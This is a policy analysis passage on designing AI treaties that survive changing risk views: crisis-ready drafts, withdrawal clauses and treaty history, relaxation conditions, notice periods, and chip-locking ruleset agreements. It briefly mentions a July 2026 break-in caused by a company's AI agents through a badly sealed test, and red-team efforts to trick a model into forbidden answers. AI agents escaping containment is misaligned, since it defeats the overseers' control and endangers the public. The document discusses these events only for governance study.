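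How easily the doubter can end a stop depends heavily on the default. If the stop lapses unless both partners renew it, the doubter can end it by doing nothing. If it instead continues until the agreed test is passed or both partners agree to lift it, the doubter has to persuade someone or break the agreement openly. A developer will accept this stricter default more readily if the clause also says when the stop can be relaxed, so that it cannot become permanent by accident.

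### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues apply the idea of advance agreement to whole treaties. They argued in March 2026 that rivalry between the United States and China made binding cooperation nearly impossible for the time being, but that a crisis might change this by making inaction look worse than cooperation. They therefore argued that governments should prepare measures in advance so that they could adopt them quickly in a crisis.

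Such an "off-the-shelf" agreement would need a fixed core that defines its scope and main duties, separate parts that governments could combine to suit the crisis, and existing bodies ready to enforce it. Agreed red lines would specify which events activate which measures. Governments would also prepare domestic emergency powers, such as powers to demand data from companies or temporarily restrict their operations, that start automatically under defined conditions. Courts would check for abuse of these powers. AI safety institutes would have a formal role in a crisis in addition to their research.

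The paper's example of a treaty text that was ready early is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which reduces the use of HFCs, coolants that replaced ozone-damaging chemicals but warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it. This is good evidence that a draft saves time once politics change. It is weaker evidence that a draft helps in a crisis, since no sudden disaster led to the amendment.

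Crises also differ in how much cooperation they produce. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments strengthened bank regulation. Wilkinson and colleagues say this happened because the crisis harmed the major powers alike, there was a clear account of what had gone wrong, institutions were capable, and authority was concentrated. COVID-19 was urgent and global, but governments blamed one another, experts lost public trust, and the World Health Organization could not enforce anything.

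By these standards, the break-in of July 2026 was a poor basis for a treaty. An American company's agents had caused it, China did not share equally in the harm, and people could reasonably blame it on a badly sealed test. Two months later the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel without saying publicly which incidents it would cover. A prepared draft might have filled that gap by giving officials a list of thresholds to choose from when the presidents were ready to sign. The draft would also have been easier to write before the break-in, when neither government knew whose system would cause the first serious incident.

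To make early drafting easier, Wilkinson and colleagues would leave questions of enforcement, sovereignty and how to share the burden until governments bring the agreement into force. This is a weakness, because rivals disagree most on these questions and would have less time to settle them in an emergency. A draft without them could still be useful for warnings and joint investigations, but it would not get two rivals to stop training.

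A crisis also raises concern only temporarily, so the measures governments adopt in response have to last after the concern fades. Fudenberg and Koh's result suggests that governments should set up rapid inspection immediately after a crisis, before they seem to need it. Partners can tolerate slow inspection while they are frightened, but once their fear fades they need it to be fast, and by then they may no longer agree to let inspectors in.

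## Expiry, revision and withdrawal

A partner that has become less worried about AI can cheat or shut out inspectors, but it can also leave openly. Many agreements have a withdrawal clause, which lets one partner leave lawfully, usually after giving notice and sometimes only for stated reasons. Others end on a fixed date, or let the partners revise the limits as they learn more. Negotiators have to choose among these rules before anyone knows whose view of the risk will change, or in which direction.

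### Whether an easy exit helps an arrangement last

Most treaties let their members leave. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of 234 international agreements and found withdrawal clauses in 70% of them. She found escape clauses, which let a member suspend some duties without leaving, in 19%, including some that also had withdrawal clauses. According to her book *The Continent of International Law*, more than 80% of the economic agreements had an end date, as did just over half of the environmental ones. Only 13 agreements in the sample had none of these features.

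People who favour easy exit think of it as insurance. Suppose a state puts the chance that advanced AI is dangerous at 60%. A limit on training is worth 4 to it if the danger is real, and −8 if it isn't. If the state could never leave, it would expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 8, or −0.8, and would not sign. If it could leave as soon as it learned there was no danger, and had lost only 1 by then, it would expect 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1, or 2, and would sign.

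Critics of easy exit worry that it discourages the partner from adapting to the limit. Suppose the partner has to spend 3 on adapting its industry, and gets back 4 if the doubtful state stays but nothing if it leaves. With a 60% chance that the state stays, the partner expects to get back only 2.4, less than it spends, so it will keep its fastest research teams ready to race instead.

A notice period can satisfy both. If leaving takes a year and the doubtful state loses 3 by leaving instead of 1, it still expects 1.2 and still signs. If a year's warning lets the partner recover 2 of its spending, the partner expects 3.2 and adapts its industry. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) makes this case for environmental treaties. The legal scholar Laurence Helfer found the same trade-off in treaties generally. Exit rules that are too loose encourage states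 to leave for selfish reasons, while rules that are too strict keep states from joining or tempt them to cheat after joining. In *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, Helfer (2019) notes that Koremenos found longer notice periods where cheating is the main problem, which suggests that negotiators understand this trade-off.

In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. At least one state had left 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded in that period. Exit was rare, but more common than most lawyers had assumed.

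These figures suggest that exit clauses do not usually destroy treaties, but they can't settle the dispute. In some cases, a ministry was just dropping an obsolete treaty or replacing it with a newer version. States may also allow easy exit mainly in treaties that nobody has much reason to leave. The count also omits threats to leave. The United States threatened to leave the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and then left, to press them to change. It later rejoined both.

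Forbidding states to leave does not reliably keep them in. Helfer describes how the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, and Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, although neither organisation's founding treaty had an exit clause. They returned within a few years, and the organisations agreed to treat the departures as temporary absences.

Laboratory evidence is mixed. In *At-Will Relationships*, Wilson and Wu let players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma walk away. The value of walking away had little effect on how often players cooperated, and mainly changed whether they punished a cheat by leaving or by cheating back. But Gaudeul, Crosetto and Riener (2017) found that when leaving a joint project was easier, short-term costs and benefits played a larger part in decisions to leave. A state that must give a year's notice has time to think beyond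 the next few months.

A fixed term is a different kind of insurance. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that an end date can make a promise more credible when the future is very uncertain, as it was for 60% of the agreements in her sample. Her best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, in which exporting countries set quotas to raise the price. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow. They could agree because the quotas would last only a few years. Later agreements changed the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%, but cooperation continued for about 25 years.

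The argument for fixed terms seems to apply to AI, because uncertainty about AI is at least as great as uncertainty about coffee. But the coffee exporters expected to want another agreement when the old one ended. A state that expects to be far enough ahead in five years to win a race may sign a five-year pact, prepare quietly and refuse to renew.

### What the law of treaties allows

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) contains the general rules for leaving treaties. According to *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012), thirteen of its articles apply when states have not written their own rules. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law. The convention would matter for a binding treaty that limited AI, but it does not cover companies' promises or non-binding declarations, so it would not stop a company from leaving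 the White House Accord.

Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no terms on ending or leaving, Article 56 lets a state leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Negotiators who leave out a withdrawal clause because they cannot agree on one have therefore probably chosen the strictest rule.

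Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a state to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change. The original circumstances must also have been an essential basis of the parties' consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform.

Suppose a government accepted a cap on training because it feared losing control of AI, and new research then convinces it that AI is easy to control. It could reasonably argue that the danger was an essential basis of its consent. A new government that only interpreted the old evidence differently would have a weaker case, since the article concerns changes in circumstances, not opinions. But even with new research, a government could hardly claim that nobody foresaw the change, because negotiators know that estimates of AI risk may be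 wrong. Its duties would also be the same as before, even if it now thought the cap pointless.

In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's argument that a fundamental change of circumstances allowed it to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. Hungary had relied partly on new knowledge about environmental damage. The court held that such developments were not completely unforeseen and that the treaty allowed the parties to take account of them. A changed view of AI risk would therefore almost certainly not qualify as a fundamental change of circumstances.

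Finke thinks the change most likely to meet the test is a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. That would be a change in power, and members could hardly call it unforeseen, because he plans for it in his own proposal.

Helfer cites a legal scholar who knew of no court case that a state had won using this doctrine. He suggests that states rarely need it because most can use a withdrawal clause instead. An AI treaty whose members may change their minds about the danger should therefore include such a clause.

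A state that withdraws lawfully, unlike one that defects, announces its departure and keeps to the rules until the notice period ends. It also remains responsible for any earlier violations, as Helfer (2010) explains in *Exiting Custom*. For AI, the announcement may be the most valuable part, because it warns partners before a training programme starts, whereas they may take months to detect a secret one. If leaving is too difficult, a state with doubts about the agreement has more reason to cheat in secret, which is worse for everyone else.

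### How treaties have lost members

Finke surveyed treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before then.

| Treaty | Rule on leaving | Stated reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Any member could end it after about 14 years, with two years' notice and no reason | Japan wanted the right to a fleet as large as the American or British one | It ended for everyone in 1936 |
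| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Three months' notice, if extraordinary events threaten a state's supreme interests | North Korea cited hostile American policy and a resolution by the international nuclear agency | North Korea built nuclear weapons, and many members still reject its exit as invalid |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Six months' notice, on the same grounds | The United States wanted defences against terrorists and "rogue" states | It ended in 2002 |
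| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol (1985, 1987) | One year's notice, after four years | None | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | Three months' notice, on the same grounds as the missile treaty, within a ten-year term that the parties could extend by five | Russia cited Western support for Ukraine when it suspended its participation | Inspections never resumed, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
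| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year's notice, after three years | The United States called the terms unfair to its economy | It left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, but no other state has left |

The "extraordinary events" clause requires a departing state to give a reason, but Helfer points out that the state alone decides whether such events have occurred. North Korea exploited another weakness. It gave notice in 1993 and suspended that notice a day before it took effect. When it announced its exit again in 2003, it claimed that only one day of notice remained. An AI treaty could prevent this by requiring a state that suspends its notice to serve the full notice period if it later decides to leave.

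The Paris Agreement shows how a waiting period can delay a withdrawal until a government is nearly out of office. Donald Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but as Huikuri (2023) explains, no state could give notice in the first three years, and the notice took another twelve months to take effect. The United States therefore left in November 2020, the day after an election that Trump lost, and his successor brought the country back within four months. When Trump returned in 2025, the three-year period had passed, so leaving took only a year. The rule delayed the first exit but could not stop a later government with the same view from leaving again.

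A withdrawal clause does nothing about members who stay but stop cooperating. Russia suspended its participation in New START without withdrawing from the treaty. Parties to the Paris Agreement had to submit new climate plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September.

### Changed danger or changed power

The American exits from the Paris Agreement are the clearest cases of a state leaving an agreement after its view of the danger changed. Each time, the country's power had hardly changed, but a new government took climate change less seriously than its predecessor had and cared more about the cost of preventing it.

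Japan left the naval treaty mainly for reasons of power. The treaty allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, and Japan came to consider this ratio unacceptable. It could reach that view without believing that an arms race had become less dangerous. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it felt threatened without nuclear weapons, and it wanted them because they were dangerous.

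Both causes led the United States to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Its leaders had come to fear missiles from smaller states more than a Russian attack, and after the Soviet collapse they had less to fear from Russia's reaction. Russia suspended New START because of the war in Ukraine, and neither cause was involved.

These few famous cases are weak evidence of how common each cause is, but changes in power and unrelated conflicts seem to threaten treaties at least as much as changed beliefs do. When beliefs change, a delay before withdrawal and an easy way to rejoin can help, because an election or an accident may change them back. A shift in power is less likely to reverse, so the partners have to renegotiate their shares, as the coffee exporters did.

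Greater fear can also lead a party to leave an agreement. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, partly because the Trump administration thought the deal did too little to restrict Iran's programme. Wasil and colleagues report that Iran at first kept to the deal's limits, then complied less as American sanctions intensified. A government alarmed by a new AI model might likewise leave a weak pact in the hope of a stronger one and end up with no pact at all.

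### When to loosen the limits

Finke's proposal of July 2026 concerns relaxation conditions, which are conditions in an agreement that, once met, loosen its limits. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have capped the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and that a few less capable states have not joined the agreement.

He rates seven types of possible condition by four criteria. Accuracy is whether the condition is met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to meet it artificially. Verifiability is whether everyone can tell that it has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much freedom each state keeps to act on its own judgement. Precedent is whether earlier treaties have used such a condition successfully.

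| Relaxation condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
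| A later body sets the condition | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

If the treaty sets no condition for lifting the cap, it stays in place until every member agrees to lift it. Unanimous consent would be fairly good evidence of safety, but the cap might also outlast the danger. A time limit is simple, but the date is unrelated to safety, and companies that expect the treaty to lapse can spend its last year preparing to race.

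A period without incidents is only weak evidence that development would be safe without the cap, and someone who wanted to keep the cap could deliberately cause an incident. A single global project would remove much of the pressure to race, but any state whose participation the treaty required could keep the cap in force by refusing to join.

Preparedness means progress in safety research and in society's ability to withstand harm. It is the only condition that Finke rates high for accuracy, but it is hard to define. One possible test is whether people can trick a capable model into producing dangerous material. He describes a system that people spent about 3,000 hours trying to trick, and nobody got it to answer all ten forbidden questions. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that loosened its limits based on the first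 result would have done so too early.

Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order rests on the assumption that the members fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke expects frightened states to care less about sovereignty, which suggests they will care more about it as their fear fades. A condition that every member liked at the signing may later seem intrusive to some of them.

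His recommendation combines several of the conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose relaxation conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes in society. If the members could not agree on those conditions by the end, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. Any member could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. He models the agreement on the ozone convention, but wants the limits in place before the research instead of after it because AI develops so quickly.

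The plan is weakest at the end of the fifth year. Finke requires the members to agree on the conditions for relaxing the limits, so that these are neither too lax nor too strict. But if an extension also needs everyone's agreement, a member that no longer sees any danger can end the limits by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. If unanimity seems unlikely, Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of members decide. The cap could instead stay in force until a large majority votes to lift it, though fewer states might sign such a treaty.

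### Why four months' notice

Finke derives the notice period for withdrawal from a scenario in which a state outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit and starts to build a data centre for them. A member that sees this should be free of the cap before the outsider can catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave four months' notice on the first day of building would be free when the centre opened. Four months is a fairly short notice period, at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in an earlier study.

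If construction times fell to two months, the outsider could train for two months while the member was still bound, so the notice period would have to shrink to two months. Finke warns that construction times could fall if a smaller data centre became enough to reach the limit. If every such project took twelve months, as the fastest planned gigawatt-scale centre will, the notice period could be a year. Better monitoring of chips would also allow a longer notice period, because members would see an outsider's preparations earlier.

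But notice also protects the members who stay, and they need it to be long. A member that has stopped worrying about AI could use the same four-month exit, even if no outsider was building anything. If it already owned data centres, it could start a large training run the day it left, and its partners would have had only four months to respond or to talk it out of leaving. A treaty could allow short notice when inspectors confirm that an outsider is building, and require a year's notice in every other case. The short period could be tied to the fastest construction time on record, so that members would not have to renegotiate it whenever construction became faster.

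Finke would leave out a withdrawal clause if every capable state had joined the treaty. He bases this on the trouble such clauses have caused and on the relative success of the naval treaty, which nobody could leave early. Omitting the clause would prevent a member with doubts from leaving lawfully, but it could also make secret defection more attractive to that member.

### Who may change the rules

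A fixed cap on computing becomes looser as algorithms improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years the cap will allow models that would originally have needed eight times the limit, and after five years about 180 times. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed therefore include regular revisions, from once a year to every couple of months. The partners must decide who can make these revisions and what happens if they disagree.

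Aarne and Petrie examine ruleset agreements, which build the limits into AI chips. In their basic design, a small group of major states, the approvers, must all sign any new rules. Each version expires after a set time, such as three months. A chip with expired rules locks until its owner installs new ones, so nobody can keep using an old, looser version.

Requiring all approvers to sign protects each state from rules aimed at it, but it also lets the least worried approver decide how strict the rules can be. A voting system would avoid this, but a majority could then pass a rule that slowed only the chips one rival used. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason.

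Expiry also creates a danger, because a state that had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips could disable everyone else's chips by refusing to sign new rules. The basic design therefore lets a majority of approvers extend the old rules. It requires a majority because, if one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.

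A ratchet would let the rules change in only one direction. Aarne and Petrie describe one that allows only loosening, so that owners would not have to fear harsher rules later. This kind might suit a treaty made just after a disaster, when governments could ban almost all large computations and then permit the ones that proved safe.

How well these rules work depends on whose concern changes. Suppose three powers, A, B and C, share a cap, and each would lose 10 if all their chips were locked. In one case, B stops worrying and wants a looser cap, from which it would gain 2. In the other, A sees an alarming test result and expects to lose 15 from damage that the existing cap would allow. In each case, the other two powers want no change.

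| Rule | B's concern falls | A's concern rises |
|---|---|---|
| The cap lapses unless all three renew it | B refuses to renew, and the cap ends | If A refuses to renew, it loses even the existing cap |
| The chips lock unless all three renew the rules | B would lose 10 to gain 2, so it probably renews | A would lose 10 to avoid 15, so it can credibly refuse until the others tighten the cap |
| Any two can extend the old rules | A and C keep the cap | B and C keep the cap, and A cannot tighten it |
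| A ratchet allows only loosening | B needs the consent of A and C | Nobody can tighten the cap, even if all three want to |

An ordinary fixed-term treaty works like the first row and favours the partner that worries least. Locking the chips reverses this, because a refusal to renew then stops development instead of lifting the limits on it. On these numbers, locking works under both changes. But it fails if B has broken the locks on its own chips, since B then loses nothing by refusing. A could also exaggerate its fear to win concessions on trade. Majority extension prevents both kinds of blackmail and works well when B loses concern, but A can no longer stop the others when it alone has seen the danger.

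Aarne and Petrie consider a compromise in which only the chips used for AI research would lock, while those that run existing models would fall back on basic rules that permit ordinary use. Hospitals and banks could then keep their AI systems during a dispute. A would lose less by refusing to renew, which is useful if its alarm is justified. But if the loss from a lock fell from 10 to below 2, B could bear that loss too, and might refuse to renew and hold up everyone's research until the others loosened the cap.
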